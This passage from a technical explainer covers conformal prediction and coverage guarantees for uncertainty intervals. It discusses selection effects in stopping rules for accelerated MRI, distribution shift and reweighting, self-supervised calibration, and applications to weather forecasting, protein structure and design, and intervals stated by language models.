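Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee coverage for the interval at which such a scan stops. Suppose a scan has up to four accelerated rounds, each with 95% coverage over all patients. In each round, a different 5% of patients could get an interval that is wrong but narrow enough to stop the scan. Up to 20% of patients would then leave with a wrong interval, even though each round met its target. This is the selection problem from earlier, because a scan stops only when its interval is narrow.

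In practice the loss can be much smaller. In their study of image quality, Wen and colleagues stopped each scan when the bound on DISTS reached an acceptable level. Coverage across all the test images was at least 95.0% in every round, but it was 93.2% for the bounds at which the scans stopped. When they used PSNR instead of DISTS, coverage at the stopping point was 95.1%. So the effect depends on the score, and a developer can't assume it will be harmless.

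In the minimax paper, Wen and colleagues solve this by treating the intervals from all the rounds as several targets and calibrating them together. If every interval contains the true value, the one at which the scan stops must contain it too, whatever the stopping rule. In their simulations, this restored the intended coverage, but the scans needed more data than with separate calibration. The same method can handle several diagnoses. With five rounds and five conditions, there are 25 intervals to calibrate together, and the average scan gets longer as the number of conditions grows.

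CUTE-MRI's guarantee applies to a single interval, so it would need a similar correction to cover the stopping rule. Even the corrected guarantee would be an average over everyone scanned, so coverage could be lower for the scans that stop early.

### Returning an image or sending it for review

When more data isn't available, a system can withhold a doubtful image. *SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) does this for factory inspection, where software looks for defects in electron microscope images. For each blurred, noisy image, it chooses the original or one of five restored versions, or sends the case to a person for review. One restored version comes from a neural network, and the others from simple enlargement, smoothing and sharpening.

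The system has to limit two error rates among the images it returns:

- **Lost evidence:** the image has a defect, but the detector finds less than 25% of the defect's pixels.
- **Excess detections:** the detector flags more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the defect.

The first rate counts only returned images that have a defect. Otherwise, a system could reduce it just by returning many clean images.

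After fixing the rules for choosing and returning images, the developer counts the errors on a separate set. For each of the two error rates, they calculate an upper bound, which is the highest true rate at which so few errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring. The system passes if both upper bounds are at most 15%. If either true rate is above 15%, it has at most a 10% chance of passing.

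In one training run, the system returned 158 certification images with defects, and 14 of them (8.9%, with an upper bound of 13.5%) had lost evidence. It returned 169 images, of which 12 (7.1%, with an upper bound of 11.3%) had excess detections. This version passed and returned 60% of the images in a further test.

But it was the only one of five training runs to pass. Two never found a suitable cut-off for returning images, one failed both limits, and one failed the limit for excess detections. A system that always used ordinary bicubic enlargement, with the same option of review, passed in three of the five runs. Yang and Wang warn against training several versions and using whichever passes. With five attempts, the guarantee would allow up to a 50% chance of choosing one that should have failed. A version that passes is also safe only for images similar to those used to certify it. On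 defect types excluded from training and certification, the lost-evidence rate rose to between 81% and 90%.

The neural network's restorations show why a system needs both limits. They were closest to the true images by PSNR and lost evidence in only 6.7% of test images with defects, compared with 46% to 49% for the original and simple enlargements. But they had excess detections in 51% of images, compared with 3% to 4% for the others. Some of these detections may come from invented structure, although the detector can also make mistakes on an accurate image.

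### What a chosen target leaves out

All these methods require someone to choose the target before calibration. A radiologist who notices an unexpected shadow can't use the interval for a torn meniscus to judge whether the shadow is real. Even if the developer had calibrated many measurements in advance, choosing one because it looks unusual in this patient would bring back the selection problem.

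The network's score may also be wrong on the true image. Suppose the network gives a torn meniscus a score of only 0.10 on a full scan. An interval from 0.08 to 0.12 on the accelerated scan counts as correct because it contains 0.10, but the doctor still misses the tear. A network that gave every knee a score of 0.3 would have intervals of zero width and perfect coverage. A scanner using fixed-width intervals would then stop at the first round, even though the score carries no information about the patient. A developer could instead calibrate against surgical findings, but would need them for every calibration case.

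False details that don't affect the target can pass unnoticed. If all 32 reconstructions show the same intact meniscus, the interval for a tear can be narrow even if the bone beside the meniscus contains an invented lesion. Cheung and colleagues' method can flag a plausible-looking reconstruction when its fat volume is outside the calibrated range, but a false blood vessel would hardly change the fat volume. More targets help only with problems the developer anticipated. A radiologist could still use the detail-pasting test to check an unexpected detail.

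## What happens when a new case differs from the calibration data?

The guarantee no longer applies, and coverage can drop far below its target while the intervals look the same as before. The guarantee holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. A hospital can break that condition by buying a new scanner, shortening its scans, or treating patients with a disease that the calibration set lacks. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review on brain networks, points out that large brain-imaging projects break it routinely because their sites differ in magnet strength (1.5, 3 or 7 tesla), manufacturer-specific scan sequences, and patient populations.

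### A noisier scanner

In the earlier tumour example, every patient got an interval of 4 ml either side of the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 90% coverage means their standard deviation is 4/1.645 ≈ 2.43 ml. Now suppose a new scanner doubles it to 4.86 ml and the intervals stay the same. They extend only 4/4.86 ≈ 0.82 standard deviations either way, so coverage is

P(|Z| ≤ 0.82) ≈ 59%,

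where Z is a standard bell-curve variable. The hospital would need intervals of ±8 ml to get back to 90%. A constant error can do even more damage. If a new protocol made every estimate 4 ml too high, with the original spread around that, coverage would be about 50%.

Some changes do not reduce coverage, because coverage depends only on the scores used for calibration. If the interval is x̂ ± 1.5u and extra noise doubles both the errors and the network's estimate of u, coverage stays at 90%. A network may respond sensibly even to something it has never seen, as when intervals widened around an artificial bright lesion, but this is not guaranteed.

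A change in the mix of cases can also reduce coverage. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled a test set to change the proportions of the diagnoses, and coverage fell short even though the images came from the same source. In the earlier email test, the error rate was about two and a half times as high for spam as for genuine email, so in a mailbox with 80% spam, the overall rate would be about 8% instead of the intended 5%.

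### What counts as one case

A calibration set can be much smaller than it looks. Neighbouring slices of a knee show nearly the same anatomy from the same scan, so a model that does badly on one will probably do badly on the next. If N slices come from patients with m slices each, and the scores of two slices from the same patient have correlation ρ, a standard rule of thumb puts the effective number of independent cases at

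N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Wen and colleagues' image quality study used 2,188 slices from 100 knees, or about 22 per knee. These slices are equivalent to about 190 independent cases if ρ = 0.5, and to 100 if ρ = 1.

Their main MRI experiments have the same problem as the 2022 knee experiment. They calibrate on a random 70% of the slices, so the coverage guarantee applies to other slices of the same knees, not to new patients. A developer can fix this by calibrating on one random slice per patient. With the 2022 image method, the developer can instead average the miss rate over each patient's slices and count each patient once in Hoeffding's inequality.

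Wen and colleagues also ran a test with one slice per knee. They calibrated on the centre slices of 70 knees, with a target coverage of 90%, and met the target on the centre slices of the other 30. They then tested slices progressively closer to the edge of the knee, in ten steps. Coverage stayed well above 90% throughout for the bounds on SSIM and DISTS, and fell below 90% for PSNR only after the seventh step. For LPIPS, another perceptual score, coverage tended to decrease slightly. These results are encouraging, but the shift was mild. All the images came from one dataset, and the off-centre slices could belong to knees already in the calibration set.

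If the next patient comes from a hospital outside the calibration set, a thousand calibration patients from two hospitals count, in the worst case, as only two cases. Under the rank argument, a finite interval with 90% coverage would then require at least nine hospitals.

### Coverage on new devices and populations

Four recent studies, all with a 90% coverage target, measured coverage on data from a different source. Three of them predict categories, so the output is a set of possible answers instead of an interval, but the calibration argument is the same. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* graded eye disease from photographs of the retina. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* classified skin lesions, and *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication,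 and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) predicted chronic kidney disease. The fourth, *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction*, predicted a number, the temperature at which a polymer softens.

| Prediction | What changed | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade of retinal disease | image collection | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Type of skin lesion | type of device | 90.4% | 84.2% |
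| Kidney disease | patient population | 97% | 22–25% |
| Softening temperature | chemical structures | 89.9% | 85.1% |

The retinal figures are for the method with the largest drop; other methods kept up to 76.6% with the same network. In the skin test, the average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 possible diagnoses, so the method partly adapted to the new device. In the kidney test, one model gave each patient in the new population a single answer, which looks like complete confidence, but it was wrong for roughly three quarters of them.

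Shor and Bronstein (2026), in *MRI Reconstruction Risk Estimation from Inference Dynamics*, tested whether interval widths still track errors on a different type of MRI scanner, but they didn't measure coverage. They calibrated quantile intervals for three reconstruction networks on fastMRI brain scans, then applied them unchanged to M4Raw, a set of brain scans from a low-field scanner. The table shows the correlation between an image's average interval width and the logarithm of its overall error.

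| Network | fastMRI | M4Raw |
|---|---|---|
| XPDNet | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| VarNet | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| PromptMR+ | 0.86 | 0.42 |

The M4Raw figures are imprecise because the 400 slices come from only 25 patients. Shor and Bronstein estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole patients and found a standard error of 0.22 for XPDNet.

VarNet kept the best correlation, but its reconstructions failed. Its median squared error, as a fraction of the true image's total squared brightness, rose from 0.006 to 2.42, whereas a completely black image would score 1. Intervals can therefore rank images reasonably well on a new scanner even when none of the images is usable.

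Shor and Bronstein's own score, which predicts the error from the images a network produces before its final output, did worse on VarNet. Its correlation with the error fell from 0.85 to −0.94, so it ranked the worst images as the best. They point out that nobody can detect such a reversal from the score alone. Detecting it requires cases from the new scanner with known ground truth.

### Calibrating again, or reweighting

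The most reliable fix is to recalibrate on cases from the new source. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated on 1,000 images from an outside dataset and tested on another 1,000. Coverage was 90.2% for a target of 90% and 94.6% for a target of 95%. Wen and colleagues likewise advise calibrating on scans with the same anatomy, scanner manufacturer and field strength as those the model will be used on.

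Shor and Bronstein used full scans from just four M4Raw patients to correct the reversed score, and its correlation with the error was then 0.94 in the remaining patients. But four patients are too few to guarantee 90% coverage with a finite interval.

If the new hospital has plenty of scans but no ground truth, it can reweight the old calibration cases. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the measurements y have a new distribution but that the distribution of the true value x for any given y is unchanged. Let

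w(y) = (probability density of y in the new population) / (its density in the calibration population).

Calibration case i then gets the weight

pᵢ = w(yᵢ) / (w(y₁) + … + w(yₙ) + w(y)),

where y is the new patient's measurement. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the weights of all calibration cases with that score or lower add up to at least 1 − α. The new patient's own share of the weight counts as an infinitely large error. With equal weights, this is the ordinary method.

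Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are under 70 and 20 are older, while the new hospital has equal numbers of both. A younger patient gets a weight of w = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and an older one gets w = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each older patient's error now counts four times as much as a younger patient's, but there are still only 20 older patients. A common formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 64 instead of 100.

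Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weighting method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix of test conditions. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8%. Coverage then varied more from trial to trial, as expected, because weighting reduces the effective number of calibration cases. The researchers used the exact weights, which a hospital would not have.

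### Where weighting fails

One difficulty is that a large ratio can make the interval infinitely wide. If a type of scan is 21 times as common at the new hospital, and the other 100 or so weights are close to 1, a new patient with such a scan has about 21/121 ≈ 17% of the total weight, which exceeds the permitted 10%. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers a similar case, with a ratio of about 21 for a few inputs and 0.99 for all others, and notes that scaling any guarantee by the largest ratio effectively makes the calibration set 21 times smaller. Weighting cannot correct for a type of scan that never occurred in the calibration population.

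The hospital also has to estimate the ratio. A common way is to train a classifier to tell new scans from calibration scans. If it gives calibration scan i a probability p̂ᵢ of being new, then, as *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) does for brain tumour volumes,

wᵢ = (n_cal / n_new) × p̂ᵢ / (1 − p̂ᵢ).

With equal numbers of scans, a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. If the scanners differ so much that the classifier is always right, every calibration scan gets a weight near zero, and reweighting cannot correct for the difference.

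In *COMPASS*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan (2025) tested estimated weights on intervals for the area of a structure in an image. In microscope images of bowel tissue, they put more of the difficult cancers in the test set than in the calibration set. The unweighted intervals missed the 90% target, and so did two methods with weights from the network's internal features. In a second test, on skin lesions, weights based on the true diagnoses failed. Only their own method, which calibrates changes to features deep inside the network, kept its coverage in both tests. They warn that the weights may be inaccurate for large shifts. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports no benefit from weighting in a move between groups of pancreatic cancer patients, with coverage of 84.7% with and without weights against a target of 95%.

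The assumption about x and y is a more basic problem for reconstruction. In the earlier example, the scanner records only the average of two pixels. If 4% of objects at the old hospital and 50% at the new one are (2, 8), and all the others are (5, 5), the scanner reads 5 for every object at both hospitals, so every weight is 1. An interval that contains only the value 5 for the second pixel has 96% coverage at the old hospital and 50% at the new one. Weighting can't correct this because the change lies entirely in the null space. A disease that barely shows in the measurements would cause the same failure.

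### How much coverage can a shift cost?

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit the damage without assuming anything about the type of shift. Their developer chooses a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually giving less weight to cases likely to differ from the new one, such as older scans. The loss of coverage is then at most

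Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when the new case swaps places with case i. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most 2Dᵢ − Dᵢ², where Dᵢ is the total variation distance between the error distributions of case i and the new case.

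Suppose 500 calibration scans predate a software update and have D = 0.2, while 500 recent ones have D = 0.02. With equal weights, the bound allows a coverage loss of 20 percentage points. Reducing the weight of the old scans to 0.1 lowers the allowed loss to 7 points. If the cases are in fact exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights do not weaken the coverage guarantee. The method by Tibshirani and colleagues lacks this protection because its weights must match the actual shift.

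The bound can be loose. For the scanner that doubles the standard deviation, D is about 0.32, so the bound guarantees only 36% coverage, although actual coverage is 59%. When all calibration cases come from one distribution, a simpler bound in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* limits the loss of coverage to D, which guarantees at least 58% here. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) constructs an example in which the bound by Barber and colleagues allows a loss of 200 percentage points, and so guarantees nothing, and derives tighter bounds from a different distance.

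A hospital would also have to know D, which is impractical to estimate without the densities of the two distributions. If it had enough ground truth from the new scanner to estimate how the errors have changed, it could simply recalibrate.

### Adjusting as the answers arrive

Some predictions come with an answer soon afterwards. A forecast of tomorrow's share price volatility is an example, and Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the answers to correct the intervals continuously. After each prediction, the method updates the error rate αₜ that it uses for the next interval:

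αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which is the intended ratio. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide until enough hits have brought it back.

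After T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

whatever the data do, even if someone chose them to defeat the method. With α₁ = 0.1 and the same γ, this is about 181/T. It takes roughly 10,000 predictions to guarantee a miss rate within 2 percentage points of the target. A larger γ shortens the wait but makes the widths swing more. In tests on share prices, the ordinary method failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to 90%.

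This guarantee holds only on average over time, and it doesn't ensure that the intervals are useful. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of predictions around COVID-19, found that the method restored coverage after a severe shift but made the prediction sets much less informative.

In accelerated MRI, patients usually get only the short scan, so there is no full scan to check the interval against. A hospital could give a random sample of patients both scans and update αₜ only for them. At ten such patients a week, 10,000 updates would take about 19 years.

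### When the ground truth is wrong

Even when a new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, calibration makes intervals cover the reference images, which can differ from the true objects. An MRI reference image, for example, is itself a reconstruction. Metzler, Mousavi and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator*, note that noiseless ground truth is rarely available in medical imaging, microscopy or astronomy.

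The effect depends on whether the model and the reference make the same mistakes. Suppose the model's error and the reference's error both have a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, so calibration sets the intervals to ±2.33. These intervals are wider than necessary, but they contain the true value 98% of the time.

Suppose the model reproduces the reference's error and adds an independent error of its own, each with a standard deviation of 1. Calibration measures only the second error and sets the intervals to ±1.645. The total error has a standard deviation of √2, so the intervals cover the true value about 76% of the time, although every calibration check would show 90%. This could happen if the software that made the references smoothed away small lesions and the model learned to do the same.

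Astronomers infer maps of dark matter from how its gravity distorts the shapes of distant galaxies. They have no true images of dark matter to calibrate on, so they usually use simulations. But a simulation assumes particular values for the properties of the universe that the maps are supposed to help measure.

### Calibrating without ground truth

Everink, Tamo Amougou and Pereyra (2025), in *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems*, calibrate with measurements alone. Their score is the error in the measurements that the reconstruction predicts,

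s = ‖Ax − Ax̂‖² / m,

where m is the number of measurements. The true image x is unknown, but Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) gives the right value on average:

SURE = ‖y − Ax̂‖²/m − σ² + (2σ²/m) × div(Ax̂).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and div adds up how strongly each predicted measurement responds to a small change in the corresponding recorded one.

Two extreme models show how SURE works for a camera that records every pixel directly, with noise. A model that returns the noisy photograph unchanged has a mismatch of zero, and div = m because each output equals its input. SURE is then 0 − σ² + 2σ² = σ², which is correct because the remaining error is the noise. A model that always returns the same grey image has div = 0. Its average mismatch is its true squared error plus σ², so subtracting σ² gives the true error.

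The method computes SURE for many measurements and takes a high quantile, as ordinary calibration does with known errors. Everink and colleagues used 900 noisy or blurred photographs for calibration and 200 with known originals for testing. Coverage was nearly the same as when they calibrated with ground truth. A hospital could in principle calibrate on its own everyday scans this way, which would remove the shift between the calibration data and the patients.

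However, the method requires Gaussian noise with a known variance and a known, linear forward model. If the developer assumes half the noise's real standard deviation, SURE's estimate for a model that returns the photograph unchanged will be a quarter of the true squared error. *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025) extends the method to the noise in photon counts. The measurements must still be exchangeable, and the guarantee is only approximate because SURE is an estimate.

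Everink and colleagues also require a forward model with no null space, which rules out the idealised accelerated scan. If the truth is (2, 8) and the model returns (5, 5), the predicted average is correct, so the score is zero. The resulting region would still contain the truth, but only because it is unbounded in every direction that the scanner can't detect. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the image error is small.

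In *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification*, Aldridge, Liaudat and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to dark matter maps, where the null space is almost empty. To make the region vary from image to image, they flip, rotate or shift each reconstruction, simulate a new noisy measurement of it, reconstruct the image from that measurement, and undo the flip, rotation or shift. The more the results differ from the first reconstruction, the larger the region. They then use SURE to calibrate the region's size.

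With 1,000 simulated observations for calibration and 1,000 for testing, coverage closely followed the target at every level. Unlike a real survey, the simulations had uniform noise and no gaps in the data. Astronomers also have only one sky to observe, so they would have to find a substitute for the 1,000 exchangeable observations. The method gives one limit on the error of the whole map, so it can't show which part is wrong.

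### Detecting unfamiliar scans

A hospital could use software to flag scans that look unlike the calibration set, then give those patients a full scan. The rank argument can guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. If the software scores how unusual each scan is, and flags a new scan when it ranks among the 5 most unusual out of 100 (itself and 99 calibration scans), it will flag at most 5% of patients who are exchangeable with the calibration patients.

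Missed detections have no matching guarantee. In the two-hospital example, every scan has the same reading, so no detector could tell from the scans alone that half the intervals are now wrong. Neither coverage nor detection can be guaranteed in general without some restriction on how the new population can differ.

Detectors also react to harmless changes. In the COVID-19 study, two standard tests for distribution shift found a shift in every task, but coverage after the shift ranged from 12% to 100%. The tests couldn't distinguish tasks where the guarantee had failed from those where it still held.

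Checking the reconstruction against the raw data can expose some failures. When VarNet failed outright on the low-field scanner, the mismatch between its images and the measurements had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the true error. For PromptMR+ on the same scans, the correlation was only 0.15, so the check would have been little use for finding its worse images.

The kidney disease study suggests monitoring coverage itself, since a drop from 97% to 22% is a clear sign that the model is outside its valid domain. Monitoring coverage also catches changes that leave the scans looking the same, but the hospital needs the true answer for at least some new patients. If it checked 50 patients using intervals meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, it would expect about 5 misses. At the noisier scanner's 59% coverage, it would see about 20.

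### Changes made on purpose

An attacker could also alter a measurement slightly to change the reconstruction. This breaks exchangeability, because the attacker picks the change that does the most damage to that case. In the earlier example of an unstable model, altering one reading by just 0.06 moved both pixels by 3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 10.

If the intervals have a fixed width and no permitted change can move a pixel's reconstruction by more than B, extending every interval by B at both ends preserves coverage, because the error after the attack is at most the original error plus B. For the unstable model, B would be 3, so each interval would widen by 6 and cover most of the brightness scale.

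## Does the safeguard work outside imaging?

Researchers have used calibration to restore average coverage for weather forecasts, predictions about designed proteins and the numerical answers of language models. Coverage is easiest to maintain for weather, because the true value is known soon after each forecast, and hardest for language models, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask.

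### Weather models and simulations

In a weather forecast, a fabricated detail might be a sharply defined band of rain that never arrives, or a calm day that turns out stormy. The cause resembles the null space in imaging. Today's observations fit many slightly different states of the atmosphere, and these diverge over several days, so very different forecasts can be consistent with the same data.

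Neural weather models learn to forecast from past data, so they need much less computing power than conventional models that solve physical equations. In *Valid Error Bars for Neural Weather Models using Conformal Prediction*, Gopakumar, Oskarrson and colleagues (2024) calibrated one such model, Hi-LAM, which forecasts 17 variables, such as temperature and wind, across the Nordic region up to 57 hours ahead. They calibrated it on data from September 2021 and tested it on data from September 2022, so that both sets came from the same season. Each combination of place, variable and lead time had its own cut-off, about 20.6 million in all.

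With a 90% target, calibrated intervals had 91.09% coverage for a version that makes a single forecast and 91.08% for one that also predicts its own standard deviation. Without calibration, the second version's coverage was only 74.62%. Its calibrated intervals averaged 0.96 standardised units wide, compared with 1.13 for the single-forecast version. If one unit is a variable's usual standard deviation, someone who knew only the long-run climate would need intervals about 3.3 units wide. The single-forecast version gave wide intervals for sunlight even at night because its widths depended on the lead time and not on the hour of the day.

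However, Hi-LAM was trained on forecasts from a conventional weather model, and the test also used that model's forecasts as the truth. The intervals therefore show how far Hi-LAM may be from the conventional forecast, not from the actual weather.

Hi-LAM is a surrogate, a fast model that imitates a slow simulation. Calibration data for surrogates are fairly easy to get, because the developer can rerun the simulation for any conditions of interest. This is why the calorimeter and physical-field studies could check coverage against a known truth, while the fusion study had only another reconstruction for comparison. But the guarantee doesn't cover error in the simulation itself. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that conformal intervals carry no guarantee outside the range of the calibration data, where an engineer looking for a new design may well want to use the surrogate.

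### Checking forecasts against the weather

Weather forecasters can check their intervals every day. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) checks the intervals of three leading global models: Google DeepMind's GenCast, Google Research's NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each model produces an ensemble of 25 to 56 forecasts for the same period. The researchers took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a 90% interval for temperature or rainfall.

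Between 2022 and 2024, most cases had intervals that contained the true value too rarely. Small ensembles may explain part of this, as with the 32-sample intervals for simulated physics. Intervals from even a perfect ensemble of 25 forecasts would contain the true value only about 83% of the time. But Asch and colleagues point out that a huge ensemble would still have the errors of the model that produced it.

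They corrected the intervals with a version of the adaptive method from the previous section that allows for the five-day wait before a five-day forecast can be checked. Coverage was within 1 percentage point of the target after a few days and within 0.1 points after about a month. These figures must be averages over many places, because a month has only about 30 daily forecasts, so one extra miss at a single place would change its coverage by more than 3 points. The correction barely changed a standard score that penalises both errors and unnecessary spread, so it didn't bring coverage close to the target simply by making every interval very wide.

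Coverage was worse on extreme days, which the researchers defined as days above the 95th percentile for that place and date, usually based on the years 1979 to 2018. Because extreme days are rare, overall coverage can be good even when coverage on those days is poor. The correction improved coverage for extreme temperatures but left it below the target. It helped only marginally with extreme rainfall, so a city preparing for floods would still get less reliable intervals for the days of heaviest rain.

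A changing climate also weakens the assumption of exchangeability, because hot days in 1990 and 2026 don't come from the same distribution. A fixed correction gradually goes out of date. Daily updates can follow a slow trend, but they widen the intervals only after an observation falls outside them, which is too late for the start of an unprecedented heatwave.

Most of these tests checked the intervals against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the models had also trained on. If a model has learned ERA5's errors, the coverage check won't reveal them. The method also corrects each place separately, so a flood forecaster who needs an interval for the total rain in a river basin would have to calibrate that total directly.

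### Invented order in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and most chains fold into a stable shape. AlphaFold, a family of models from Google DeepMind, predicts the coordinates of the atoms in that shape. Some parts of proteins, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no stable shape and move between many. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a compact fold for such a region that looks as plausible as a real one.

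*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) describes how AlphaFold 3's developers tried to prevent this by adding structures predicted by another model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. AlphaFold-Multimer represents disordered regions as loose, extended loops, so AlphaFold 3 could learn to do the same. A biologist who sees such a loop can then suspect disorder.

AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains that this is the model's prediction of another score, LDDT, which requires the true structure. To calculate LDDT, researchers take pairs of atoms up to 15 ångströms apart in the true structure and measure the percentage of those distances that the prediction preserves to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. They then average the four percentages. If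 the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, for example, LDDT is 70.

A pLDDT below 50 often indicates disorder. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that AlphaFold 2's pLDDT predicted disorder with an AUC of 0.897, so a randomly chosen disordered residue had a lower score than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* reports scores below 50 for 78% of the human residues that other software predicted to be disordered.

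AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, can also miss invented structure. *Fold or flop* examined 273 proteins with experimentally confirmed disorder and found that AlphaFold 2 often drew long helices in the disordered regions. Standard quality scores couldn't separate these from real helices. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared pLDDT with experimental records for 72 proteins. They classified 22% of residues as hallucinations, counting both disordered regions predicted as ordered and ordered regions predicted as disordered. Because they used pLDDT for the comparison, the score failed to flag any of the invented folds they counted. They chose proteins known for disorder, so the rate for ordinary proteins is probably much lower.

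A pLDDT of 90 is a network's estimate of its own accuracy, and it doesn't guarantee how often the atoms will be within a stated distance of their true positions. A developer could calibrate a lower bound on LDDT, much as researchers did for the quality of MRI images. But every calibration protein would need an experimental structure, and an atom in a disordered region has no single true position for an interval to contain. A better target would be whether a residue is disordered, because experiments can establish that.

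### When the model chooses the cases

Biologists also use regression models to design proteins. They measure a property such as brightness for some sequences, train a model on the results, and use it to find new sequences with higher predicted values. A fabrication here is a protein that is predicted to glow brightly but doesn't. The search makes such errors more likely, because it favours sequences whose brightness the model overestimates.

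Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, built intervals that allow for this. In their experiments, the probability of proposing a sequence x is proportional to

exp(λ × predicted brightness of x).

Here λ controls how strongly the search favours high predictions and is unrelated to the factor that scales intervals elsewhere. If two sequences differ by 1 in predicted brightness, the search is about 7 times as likely to propose the one with the higher prediction at λ = 2, and about 400 times as likely at λ = 6.

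The designed protein isn't exchangeable with the measured ones, and the ordinary weights for distribution shift don't fully solve this because the measured proteins also determined what the model would propose. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore imagine swapping the new protein with each measured protein in turn. After a swap, the model would have trained on slightly different data and favoured slightly different designs. The weight for measured protein i is

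vᵢ = (probability that the model trained after the swap would propose protein i) / (probability of protein i in the original data).

The new protein's brightness is unknown, so the method repeats the calculation for a range of trial values. A value stays in the interval if its error isn't unusually large compared with the weighted errors of the other proteins. Protein engineers often know the probabilities in these weights because they chose both the original experiment and the design rule. With plenty of data, they can also set aside a calibration set. The model is then fixed before calibration, so ordinary weighting is enough.

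The researchers tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with known brightness, using 96 to 384 for training. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to the 90% target, reaching at most 92.4%. But the intervals widened as λ increased. With 96 training proteins and λ = 4, many intervals contained the full range of brightness in the dataset, so the engineer could learn nothing from them.

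A second test involved designing shell proteins for a virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. With 10,000 calibration sequences, coverage was again very close to 90%, but at λ = 7, more than 17% of the intervals were infinite.

An infinite interval is still useful if it stops the engineer from paying for a laboratory test based on a worthless prediction. The intervals can also help to choose λ. For the viral proteins, λ = 4 or 5 gave designs with better predicted values than the original sequences, without too many infinite intervals. For red fluorescence, the predictions alone would have favored raising λ above 2, because predicted brightness kept rising, but fewer designs then had intervals entirely above the brightness of one of the parent proteins.

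The selection problem returns if the engineer tests only the designs with the highest predictions, unless the calculation of the weights includes that step.

### Language models that state intervals

A language model can invent a precise, plausible figure with no basis, such as the share of a country's adults who have diabetes. Users can ask for an interval too, but the model writes it in the same way as the figure, so it has no guarantee. Three studies tested such intervals:

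- Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models gave their answers as powers of ten.
- Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for statistics about health, personality and jobs.
- Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked eleven models 1,000 questions about future events, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search older news articles first.

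| Study | Requested coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9–44%, depending on the model and settings |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5–79.1%, depending on the model |

Requesting a higher confidence level sometimes barely changed how often the intervals contained the answer. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when the target was 90% and 64% when the target was 99%. Qin and Andriushchenko found that most models' intervals contained the answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. The models still tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were worse.

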